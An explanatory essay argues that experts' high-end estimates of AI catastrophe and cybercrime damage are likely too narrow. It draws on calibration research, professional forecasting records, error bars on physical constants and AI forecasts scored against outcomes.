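# Why expert worst-case estimates of AI catastrophe may still be too narrow

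## What a worst-case estimate says and how it can be too narrow

Expert elicitation means asking specialists to estimate numbers that nobody can yet measure. Engineers have used it for decades to judge the risks of nuclear plants, and AI risk researchers now use it too because the harms that worry them most have not happened. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, surveys 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. Severity estimates put a figure on damage, based on the findings of red teams (testers who try to make an AI system do harm) and models of criminal misuse. Safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, depend on assumptions about how bad the rare outcomes could get. In all of this work, an expert may give a low and a high figure along with a best guess. Readers tend to mistake the high figure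 for the worst case, and it is often too low even for what it is meant to represent.

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimated that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate was meant to give AI developers a baseline for judging how much extra crime their models might cause. A 90% interval normally runs from the estimator's 5th percentile to the 95th, with the median as the middle figure. Read that way, the estimate implies a 5% chance that the true cost is under $100 billion, an even chance that it is above $500 billion, and a 5% chance that it is above $1 trillion.

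Analysts usually ask for each number separately. *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) gives the example of asking an expert for the profit that an airline has, in the expert's view, a 5% chance of exceeding next year. That figure is the expert's 95th percentile.

An expert who gives a 95th percentile expects the true value to exceed it one time in twenty. Across ten independent, well-calibrated 95th percentiles, the chance that at least one is exceeded is about 40%. A 95th percentile also doesn't show how far above it the true value might be. Two experts can both put their 95th percentile at $1 trillion while one thinks $1.2 trillion is about the limit and the other takes $10 trillion seriously. Most outcomes that anyone would call catastrophic lie in the tail, the part of the distribution past the 95th percentile.

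Figures labeled "worst case" tend to describe a scenario rather than a percentile. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimated that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive computer worms of 2017, could have done damage on the order of $100 billion. They changed details of the real attacks, such as the accidental kill switch that stopped WannaCry after seven hours, and compared the results with extreme scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's. The $100 billion figure has no probability attached, so reading it as a 95th percentile assumes a 5% chance of greater damage that the estimate doesn't provide.

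The width of a range can matter more than its middle. Some AI companies treat $100 billion of added damage as a level that may call for extra safeguards. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that a 20% rise in cybercrime would reach that level if the baseline is $500 billion. At the 5th percentile of their baseline estimate, cybercrime would have to double to add that much, while at the 95th a 10% rise would be enough. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the same estimate and interval as the baseline for a proposed common standard on cyber harm, so if the interval is too narrow, the proposed standard will contain the same error.

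### Coverage and the ten-question test

Coverage is the share of an expert's intervals that contain the true value. For 90% intervals, it should be near 90%. Calibration is a broader term for how closely stated probabilities match how often the events or values in question occur. An expert who gives intervals narrower than their knowledge warrants is overprecise. Moore and Healy use this term to distinguish the fault from overrating one's own performance or one's standing relative to others. Studies of overprecision commonly find coverage closer to 50% than to 90%.

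One 90% interval is almost no test of an expert's calibration, since even a well-calibrated expert misses one time in ten. Ten intervals are enough for a rough test. Suppose each has a 90% chance of containing the truth and the questions are independent. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten succeed, so the chance of exactly five hits is 252 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵, or about 0.15%. Including the chances of fewer hits brings the total to 0.16%, so roughly one well-calibrated expert in 600 would get five or fewer hits. The same calculation for overconfident experts shows how well the test can distinguish them from well-calibrated ones.

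| Hits out of ten | Chance if true coverage is 90% | Chance if it is 70% | Chance if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 0.16% | 15% | 62% |
| 6 or fewer | 1.3% | 35% | 83% |
| 7 or fewer | 7.0% | 62% | 95% |
| 8 or fewer | 26% | 85% | 99% |

Five hits or fewer out of ten is strong evidence that the expert's intervals are too narrow, but a high score is much weaker evidence that they are wide enough, because an expert whose "90%" intervals contain the true answer only 70% of the time will still get eight or more hits in 38% of tests. The test also depends heavily on the questions being unrelated. If all ten concern cybercrime in the same year, one unforeseen worm could push five answers out of range at once, and those misses should count as closer to one mistake than five.

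An estimate can also be scored only if someone learns the answer. Nobody may ever be able to score the GovAI interval because, as GovAI acknowledges, no single data source captures the total cost of cybercrime. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a mid-2026 survey by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a panel that forecasts the course of AI. The survey included a question that should be easier to score, on the losses from cyber-enabled crime that victims report to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expected $70 billion in 2031, and the experts gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. The FBI will presumably publish that number, so anyone can check the forecast if rapid progress does come. But reported losses are a small part of the harm that GovAI was trying to measure, and decisions often depend on questions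 that can't be scored so cleanly.

### Too narrow, or in the wrong place

When the true value falls outside an interval, the interval may have been too narrow, or it may have been wide enough but centred on the wrong number. Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, does not distinguish between these errors. They need different fixes, because widening an interval does little good if its centre is wrong.

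Clemen and Lichtendahl examined data from an expert whose ranges seem to have been both too high and too narrow. The data came from an earlier study of the danger that space debris poses to crewed spacecraft, in which seven experts gave percentiles for quantities including the number of radar-tracked objects put into orbit in each of 26 years. For this expert, the true value fell outside the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile in 18 of the 26 years, where a calibrated expert would have missed two or three times. Twelve of the true values fell below the 5th percentile, which suggests that the estimates ran too high. But six fell above the 95th percentile, where one or two would be normal. Ranges that were only too high would not produce those six misses, which suggests that they were also too narrow.

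To pull the faults apart, Clemen and Lichtendahl fitted a model with one multiplier for the expert's median and a separate multiplier for the distance from the median to each end of the interval. The typical fitted values put the medians about two and a half times too high. The distance down to the 5th percentile was about half what it should have been, and the distance up to the 95th about an eighth. They then applied the correction to the expert's forecast for a 27th year:

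| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's forecast | 572 | 712 | 865 |
| After correction | 2 | 335 | 1,490 |

The best guess fell by half while the high figure rose by more than 70%. Doubling the interval around the expert's own median would have given 432 to 1,018, still well short at both ends. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, since Clemen and Lichtendahl call the shape of their model ad hoc, and 26 years of a single series are not 26 independent questions. Still, the expert tended to guess too high, and yet the outcome exceeded the high figure six times, which is hard to explain without overprecision.

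Expertise seems to improve the centre of an estimated range more than the chance that the range contains the truth. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked IT professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, for intervals about both the IT industry and the university, so each group was expert on one subject and novice on the other. The experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth, but experts and novices were about equally overconfident. Better midpoints alone should have made the experts' intervals contain the truth more often, so those intervals must also have been narrower.

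A low hit rate does not by itself show that people's beliefs are too narrow. *Wide of the Mark*, a study of the causes of overprecision, used chance events with known probability distributions to compare people's beliefs directly with the correct spread. People's distributions were too wide, which is hard to explain if people simply underrate uncertainty. This result may not apply to AI forecasts, where experts have no known distribution to recall and must judge how far to trust their own information.

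### A range, a probability and a disagreement

Everything so far concerns one expert's interval for a quantity. Reporting on AI risk often confuses this with one expert's probability that an event will happen, and with the spread of answers across a panel. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reduces the answers of 272 experts to a single "one-in-five chance" that AI will gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm within five years. That sentence gives no interval, and readers can't tell from it how much the experts disagreed or how confident any of them were.

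The distinction between quantities and probabilities matters even within a single model. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) breaks a cyberattack on a large corporation into six steps and separates quantities, such as the damage per attack, from probabilities, such as the chance that a given step succeeds. Experts can be overprecise about the damage, but it is less clear what it would mean to be overprecise about the chance of success.

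Intervals for a quantity are too narrow, in the sense above, when they contain the true value less often than they should. It also matters which quantity the interval describes. Halstead and Righetti explain expected damage with an attack that has a 20% chance of happening in a year and would cost $10 billion, which makes the expected damage $2 billion. The actual damage would be zero in four years out of five and $10 billion in the other, so its 95th percentile is $10 billion. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this limit in their models of AI-aided attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Their distributions describe uncertainty about average yearly harm, and they note that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. The top of such a distribution could be perfectly calibrated and still be far below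 the cost of a bad year.

A probability for a yes/no event is a single number, so the outcome can't fall inside or outside it as it can with a range. In the LEAP survey, for example, the median expert gave a 1% chance, assuming rapid AI progress, that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. The closest equivalent to overprecision for such estimates is habitually giving probabilities too close to 0 or 1, which takes a great many forecasts to detect. Suppose an expert gives 1% to each of a hundred unrelated events whose real chance is 3%. About one time in twenty, none of them will happen, and the expert will seem, if anything, to have overestimated the risk. Even if the 1% estimates were right, three or more of the events would happen about 8% of the time.

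An expert who puts the 95th percentile of losses at $1 trillion is also claiming a 5% chance that losses will exceed $1 trillion. If the expert's 90% intervals contain the true value only half the time, with the misses split evenly between the two sides, then events the expert gives a 5% chance happen 25% of the time. This is the strongest reason to worry that narrow ranges understate the risk of catastrophe, but it applies only to probabilities read off the end of an interval. It gives no reason to think that an expert who was asked directly about extinction and said 1% should have given a higher number. That expert may be wrong in either direction, and pooling many such answers raises other problems.

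Disagreement between experts need not match any expert's own uncertainty. Experts can give nearly the same best guess while each is very unsure of it, or give narrow ranges that do not even overlap. Murray and colleagues examined the link between disagreement and uncertainty in a study of nine cybersecurity experts. If experts took each other's views seriously, those furthest from the group's average should have given the widest ranges. For each expert, the researchers correlated the width of the range with the distance of the best guess from the group's average. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts apparently gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the average, while others hardly did. Murray and colleagues add that this measures agreement with the group, and the whole group could be far from the truth.

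A wide spread can also come from people answering different questions. Estimates of global cybercrime damage run from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions, a far wider range than the GovAI interval. That does not mean the interval is too narrow, since some sources count different crimes and others may be inflated because security vendors gain from large figures. In the 272-expert study, one participant objected that AI-assisted attacks already do more damage than the level the survey treated as catastrophic, which the participant put at $20 billion a year. Someone who thinks we have already passed the threshold will give a very different probability from someone who thinks it is far off, even if both expect the same future.

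For a panel, "too narrow" means that its members agree more closely than the evidence justifies, usually because they share sources or assumptions. Murray and colleagues ran into a pure case of this when they had one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts. The simulated experts varied less than the human ones, and the researchers could not rule out that the personas were simply too alike. Human panels can also agree too closely. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti asked when AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers write exploits powerful enough to drive a major worm. The median expert said 2031, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a top record in past forecasting tournaments) said 2029. Neither group offered these dates as a range, though they can look like one. AI became dramatically better at writing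 exploits during 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, and Halstead and Righetti now describe both dates as conservative.

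## Checking experts' ranges where the answer became known

Psychologists first measured overprecision with questions whose answers they could look up. Alpert and Raiffa, in experiments published in 1982, asked people for percentiles of quantities such as the number of eggs produced in a year. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed the early studies the same year and found that ranges meant to miss the true value 2% of the time typically missed it 20% to 45% of the time. Ranges meant to contain the true value half the time came much closer to their target, missing it 55% to 75% of the time.

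Widening every range by the same factor would not correct both the 50% and the 98% ranges. If people had drawn all their ranges too narrow by the same factor, and their errors followed a bell curve, missing 55% to 75% of the time with the 50% ranges would imply missing about 4% to 27% of the time with the 98% ranges. The actual miss rates for the 98% ranges were well above that, so the ranges were less accurate toward their ends, and a worst-case estimate depends on the ends.

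Most of the early data came from undergraduates, and researchers often asked them things they had little reason to know, such as how long an Asian elephant is pregnant. McKenzie and colleagues tested experts as well as novices. They put 40 questions to 43 IT professionals and 92 students and warned everyone to expect about four of their intervals to miss the true answer. On questions about percentages, experts' 90% intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' 41%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

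On questions about quantities, such as student enrolment, the experts' ranges were again better centred than the novices' but no narrower, and they contained the true answer 43% of the time, against 36% for the novices'. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students struggled because the IT figures ran into the billions, where a wide enough range looks absurd. Experts knew more about the answers on both kinds of question, but their ranges contained the answer more often only when they weren't also narrower. A second group of students, asked to predict the results for the percentage questions, expected experts' ranges to contain the answer about 75% of the time.

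### Professionals forecasting what they work with

An IT professional may know the industry well without ever having to estimate its statistics. People who estimate for a living could be better at it, and McKenzie and colleagues review several tests of this. Advertising, petroleum and money managers gave 90% and 95% intervals that typically contained the truth 40% to 60% of the time. Currency forecasters did about the same with 90% intervals for exchange rates a day or a week ahead, and no better than well-informed novices. Auditors did far better when estimating the balances in financial accounts. Their 98% intervals contained the truth 93% of the time, and their 50% and 80% intervals were, if anything, too wide. But the researchers had trained the auditors in detail and let them revise their answers, so it's hard to say how much of their advantage came from experience in auditing.

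The biggest study of professionals' ranges, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey's *Managerial Miscalibration*, surveyed American chief financial officers every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011. Each gave a low figure for the S&P 500's return over the next year, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would be lower, and a high figure, with a one-in-ten chance that it would be higher. Across more than 13,300 forecasts, these 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36.3% of the time. Even in the least volatile quarters, they contained it only 59% of the time.

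That sample contains fewer independent tests than its size suggests, because everyone was forecasting the same index and the forty overlapping one-year returns cover only about ten separate years. For example, all 280 executives who answered in early 2008 missed the 47% fall that followed. Only 5% to 8% of those invited usually replied, and nobody knows whether the others would have given wider ranges.

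The executives' average interval spanned 14.5 percentage points, while the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of past one-year returns was 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave a range wider than that gap. An ability to predict the market could justify a narrower range than history suggests, but the actual return fell outside the executives' ranges nearly two-thirds of the time.

Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, extended the data to 2017 and found coverage of 24.0% in the newer surveys and 31.5% overall. The average forecast and the average actual return were both about 5.0%, so the executives' forecasts were not too high or too low on average over the whole period. After a miss, the typical executive widened the next interval by about two percentage points, but would have had to widen it by roughly another 26 to match the historical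 spread.

Professional economic forecasters show a similar gap in a survey that doesn't ask for intervals. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters divides the possible values of growth or inflation into bins and asks each forecaster for the probability of each bin. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports on a University of California, Berkeley study of 16,559 of these forecasts, going back to 1968. The forecasters were 53% confident on average but right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right only two-thirds of the time, so outcomes they had ruled out happened in the other third. The study also found little evidence of optimism, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), so rosy forecasts are unlikely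 to explain the gap.

### Error bars on physical constants

Scientists have better grounds for their ranges than most forecasters because they can estimate much of their uncertainty from instruments and repeated trials, but their error bars still turn out too narrow. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) reviewed past measurements of physical constants such as the speed of light and counted how often a new result fell more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old one. This should happen about 2% of the time if errors follow a bell curve. Newer, more precise measurements often fell outside the old error bars.

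*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) made a much larger comparison, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Bailey paired measurements of the same quantity and divided each pair's difference by its combined uncertainty. The table gives the share of pairs that differed by more than one, two and five times their combined uncertainty.

| Measurements | More than 1 | More than 2 | More than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
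| Expected from a bell curve | 32% | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Physical constants | 42% | 22% | 7.8% |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 16% | 3.3% |
| Medical research | 47% | 18% | 2.0% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 58% | 35% | 12% |

For physical constants, disagreements of more than one unit were about a third more common than they should have been, but disagreements of more than five units were over 100,000 times more common. Error bars that look nearly right for small disagreements can therefore be badly wrong about rare, large ones. Bailey would have needed a range of 7.2 units, instead of about two, to cover 95% of the disagreements between measured constants, so even tripling the error bars would not have been enough.

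Bailey puts much of this down to mistakes and to influences nobody had thought of. For the first five years of the Large Electron Positron collider, physicists measuring the mass of a particle called the Z boson didn't know that nearby electric trains were affecting their results. Current leaking from the railway ran through the collider's vacuum pipe and changed its magnetic field. The physicists could have included this effect in their error bars only by leaving room for unknown causes.

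Large disagreements were far rarer when six experienced national laboratories measured physical standards such as length and mass, and the results came fairly close to a bell curve. But when the same laboratories measured the chemical content of samples, such as mercury in salmon, the results had heavy tails again. Their skill at judging uncertainty in physical measurements didn't carry over to chemical ones.

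### The 516 experts in 49 professional studies

Structured elicitation is closer to what AI risk analysts do than the surveys and measurements discussed so far. An analyst questions a small panel of experts about something a client needs to know. The analyst can also ask seed questions from the experts' own field, whose answers are known or soon will be, and use them to score each expert. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, gathered 49 such studies from 2006 to 2019, with 516 experts and 6,508 answers to seed questions. The subjects included volcanic eruptions, melting ice sheets, errors by air traffic controllers and the spread of Asian carp in Lake Erie. Roger Cooke isn't neutral, since he invented the scoring method these studies use, but the basic result reflects poorly on experts in general.

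Each expert gave a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for every seed question. An expert's calibration score is roughly the chance that someone whose percentiles were all accurate would get results at least as far from the expected pattern as that expert's. Of the 516 experts, 133 scored above 5%, the usual cut-off in statistics, and the other 383 (74%) failed. If every expert had been accurate, about 26 would have failed by chance.

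An expert can fail the test even if their ranges weren't too narrow. The test sorts the true values into four groups: below the expert's 5th percentile, from the 5th percentile to the median, from the median to the 95th percentile, and above the 95th percentile. For an accurate expert, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values should fall in these groups. These invented results show how the standard formula scores different patterns.

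| Seed questions | True values in the four groups | Coverage | Calibration score | Result at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 100% | 0.55 | Pass |
| 10 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 60% | 0.10 | Pass |
| 10 | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 50% | 0.014 | Fail |
| 10 | 0, 1, 9, 0 | 100% | 0.024 | Fail |
| 20 | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 70% | 0.10 | Pass |
| 40 | 6, 14, 14, 6 | 70% | 0.006 | Fail |
| 40 | 0, 20, 20, 0 | 100% | 0.04 | Fail |

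The expert with nine true values between the median and the 95th percentile never missed with a 90% interval, but fails because the median was too low almost every time. The 383 failures include experts like this as well as experts with narrow ranges, and the count alone doesn't show how many there are of each. Ranges that are too wide can also make an expert fail, as in the last row, but that takes many questions. Only one of the 49 studies, with 48 questions, had enough for excess width alone to do this. Nearly all the failures must therefore involve ranges that were too narrow, badly placed or both.

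Adding questions can also turn a pass into a fail, even if the expert performs equally well. An expert with 70% coverage and evenly spread misses passes with 20 questions but clearly fails with 40. The studies in the database used 8 to 48 seed questions, and 27 of the 49 used ten or fewer. Comparing failure rates between studies, or between this database and another, can therefore mislead unless the tests were about the same length.

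With ten questions, the test is also quite easy to pass. An expert whose 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time, with misses falling evenly on both sides, would have about a 25% chance of passing. An expert with 70% coverage would have about a 70% chance. The actual pass rate in the database was 26%, close to what ten-question tests would produce if all 516 experts had 50% coverage. Many of the tests were longer, and other mixtures of good and bad experts could produce the same figure, but a pass rate of about a quarter doesn't mean that a quarter of experts are well calibrated.

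The database's more encouraging result is that most studies had one or two experts who passed, but we'd expect most panels to have at least one even if nobody had any special ability. The average panel had between ten and eleven members. If each of ten experts had a 25% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is about 94%.

Cooke and colleagues have a better argument that some of the ability is real. For each study, they shuffled the panel's answers to each seed question among made-up experts, and repeated this 1,000 times. If the differences between experts were just luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels. By luck alone, we would expect that in only two or three studies. The best score in the real panel also tended to beat the best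 in the shuffled ones. Experts who did well on some seed questions evidently tended to do well on others.

So some experts probably are better calibrated than others, and a good score is some evidence of having found one. That expert may not be better on the question the client cares about, though, and Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, describe a long dispute over this. Bolger and Rowe argue that seed questions mostly reward skill at describing probabilities, so someone with good calibration and little knowledge of the subject can outscore a specialist. Cooke replies that the scores are meant to measure calibration, and that he sees no reason why it shouldn't carry over. Bailey's national laboratories are one reason for doubt, because they judged their uncertainties well in physical measurement but not in chemistry. A good score should therefore count for less when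 the seed questions are less like the real one.

### How much comes from the format and the questions

The way experts were tested may explain many of these results. Asking someone for two end points may itself produce a narrow range, and researchers may tend to choose tricky questions. If so, the same experts could be reasonably calibrated on ordinary questions asked in a better way.

Moore and Swift (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found that forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy over a three-year tournament. American weather forecasters did even better in the late 1960s. The U.S. Weather Bureau found that their stated chances of rain differed from how often it rained by an average of about three percentage points for the nearest forecast period and five for the furthest. But both groups gave probabilities of events,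 not ranges, and weather forecasters also learn within a day or two whether they were right.

Results also vary with how researchers measure precision. Li (2024) found that different measures correlate less than they should if they all measured the same trait. Someone who looks overprecise in one format may look less so in another, so applying a coverage figure from one kind of question to another requires some allowance for the difference.

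Changing the question format doesn't eliminate overconfidence, though. Soll, Palley and colleagues found in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people were still overconfident when they spread probability over the whole range of possible answers. The economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters also answered in bins, and the chief financial officers gave each end of the range separately, with the odds spelled out. It is hard to explain all three results solely by how people draw a 90% interval.

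The difficulty of the questions is a more serious problem for the laboratory results. Oskamp (1962) had psychologists and students judge from personality tests whether hospital patients were there for psychiatric or medical reasons. The judges were overconfident in general, but on the easy cases they were right 87% of the time and only 83% confident. A researcher who picked mostly hard cases would report a lot of overconfidence, and one who picked easy cases might report none. Analysts choose the seed questions in Cooke's database, so these may have the same problem, although they come from the experts' own fields.

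This complaint is much harder to make about the S&P 500, inflation or economic growth. Professionals already follow these figures, which weren't chosen to make forecasters look bad, and over many years the surveys cover calm periods as well as crises.

The economists' survey gives a fairly good idea of how much overconfidence remains when forecasters aren't asked for intervals and the questions aren't hand-picked. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares forecasters' errors with the uncertainty implied by their own probabilities, using forecasts from 1982 to 2022. At horizons of one to two years, the squared errors were two to four times as large as those probabilities implied. If the errors followed a bell curve, 90% intervals would have contained the outcome roughly 59% to 76% of the time, which is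 bad but a good deal better than most laboratory results. The estimates are rough, and those for inflation can't rule out that forecasters were calibrated. At horizons under three quarters, the forecasters were, if anything, underconfident.

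## Checking forecasts about AI against what happened

Economists who forecast inflation have decades of data and get a new figure every month. People who forecast AI have only a few years of results, often on new tests. Surveys also usually ask them for a best guess or a probability rather than a 90% interval. The table lists the main forecasts whose outcomes we know at least partly.

The last column gives the direction and kind of each miss. "Median" means the outcome was far from the middle estimate, which often happens even to forecasters with good intervals. "Low probability" means something happened that the forecasters had thought unlikely. "Interval" means the outcome fell outside a forecast range, and only these rows measure coverage directly.

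The MATH benchmark consists of competition math problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. FrontierMath contains problems that can take a mathematician days to solve, and Cybench contains tasks from professional hacking competitions.

| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Progress compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd on the platform Hypermind, 2021 | Best MATH score by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Faster (interval) |
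| Same crowd | Best MMLU score by June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% | Faster (interval) |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 2022 | AI reaches gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Gold in July 2025 | Faster (low probability) |
| Biology experts and generalists, 2025 biorisk study | When AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | After 2030 | By April 2025 | Faster (median) |
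| Superforecasters and biology experts, 2025 | Share of novices with language models who complete three laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% | Slower (median) |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | Best FrontierMath score | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| Same survey | Best Cybench score | 62% | 82% | Faster (median) |
| Same survey | Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Faster (median) |
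| AI researchers, 2016 | Dates of 32 milestones | 10th to 90th percentile | One outside by 2023 | Slower (interval) |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Same milestones | 10th to 90th percentile | Eight outside by 2023 | Faster (interval) |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 | Two proofs in 2026, no prize yet | Undecided |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Undecided |

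### The few intervals that anyone can score

In August 2021 a machine learning group at Berkeley offered prizes for forecasts of the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks. The forecasters came from Hypermind, which pays people for accurate probability distributions. At the time, the best model solved 6.9% of the problems in the MATH benchmark, and the crowd's best guess for the end of June 2022 was 12.7%. The actual figure, 50.3%, was in the far tail of the crowd's distribution, as was the score on a second benchmark, MMLU. Scores on the other two, which tested video recognition and resistance to doctored images, differed from the crowd's best guesses but were within the range it had considered plausible. On the doctored images, AI did worse than the crowd's best guess.

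The MATH result came out on the day the forecast was due, so the crowd would have looked much better if it had come out a day later. Hypermind also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. One forecaster later gave a 40% chance that, without the limit, his 90% interval would have contained the MMLU score, but he was 90% sure that the MATH score would still have been above his 95th percentile. A separate team, with no limit on width, had forecast MATH scores for 2026, four years after the crowd's deadline, and put the actual score of 50.3% at about the 75th percentile. The limit may therefore explain the miss on MMLU, but probably not the one on MATH.

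Some forecasters did much better the next year. The leader of the Berkeley group published his own distributions in July 2022, and the June 2023 scores fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did about as well. Hypermind's crowd had an extra month, and the MATH score fell within its range, but the crowd missed badly on MMLU for the second time. The question itself probably doesn't explain that miss, since other forecasters answered it well with less information.

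Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares two surveys of AI researchers with what AI could do by 2023. In 2016, 352 researchers gave the years by which each of 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay, had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. Only one milestone fell outside its range from the 10% year to the 90% year. The researchers were 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by 2023, and it hadn't. Alexander calls these ranges 90% intervals, but a range from the 10th percentile to the 90th is an 80% interval, so a single miss is more impressive than it would be for 90% intervals. But the test was easier than it looks, because a milestone whose range runs to 2050 can't yet have come too late.

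When the same survey was repeated in 2022 with mostly different researchers, the ranges did badly. Nine milestones had happened by the time Alexander wrote, eight of them before the year by which the researchers had given them a 10% chance of happening. But so soon after the survey, nearly any milestone that had happened had to be early, so "eight out of nine" overstates the failure. The eight are 25% of all 32 milestones, while only about 10% should ever come that early if the dates are calibrated. The eight also weren't separate surprises, because ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey ended, achieved five milestones at once, and at least three others had already happened when the researchers answered.

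Alexander suspects that researchers say a hard-looking task is about the same number of years away whenever they are asked. The typical predicted date moved back by three years between the two surveys, which were six years apart. If he is right, the 2016 ranges may have held up partly because this habit happened to produce the right years.

Carlini (2024) began a more direct test in *You should forecast the future of AI*, which put about 30 questions to readers. For half of them, readers give a low and a high figure that they are 90% sure the answer will fall between. Carlini planned to email participants every January from 2026 to 2030 to show them how accurate their predictions had been so far. The results should eventually show how often many people's 90% intervals contain the answers to the same AI questions, which none of the surveys above can show.

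### Outcomes that forecasters thought unlikely

XPT brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts in 2022 to forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade each other. The organisers included short-term questions partly to see whether people who were right about the near future held different views about the distant future. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament and also runs LEAP, reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

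The olympiad gold was the biggest surprise, but AI also did better than most participants expected on three language benchmarks. Superforecasters had given a 9.3% probability to the score that models reached on MATH, and experts had given it 21.4%. The probabilities were 7.2% and 25% for MMLU, and 20.1% and 43.5% for QuALITY, a reading test.

If these four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about one in 500 by the experts'. They weren't independent, since a better language model tends to raise every score. If a single advance was enough to bring about all four, the joint chance could be as high as that of the least likely outcome, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Even that would be a poor result for the superforecasters, though not an especially bad one for the experts.

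These results don't show that the superforecasters' intervals failed. If they gave a 9.3% chance to a MATH score at least as high as the real one, the real score was at about the 91st percentile of their distribution. On the same reading, MMLU was at about the 93rd percentile and QuALITY at about the 80th. All three scores were well above the median but below the 95th percentile, the upper end of a central 90% interval. This looks more like ranges centred too low than ranges that were too narrow.

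The superforecasters' first answers were worse. Early in the tournament, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, but AI had already reached 69.6% by June 2023. They had failed to anticipate the jump to 50% in the summer of 2022, which came at about the time they were answering. In a later round a few months afterward, they raised their forecasts considerably, and their new range probably didn't fail. In a fast-moving field, a forecaster can give a bad range just by being a few weeks behind the news.

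XPT participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies. The median superforecaster expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

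Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's. Accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so these results don't show whose estimates of catastrophe to trust.

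### A test passed early and a trial that fell short

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. The median respondent didn't expect AI to do that until after 2030, but when the researchers gave models the test, they found that AI had already done it.

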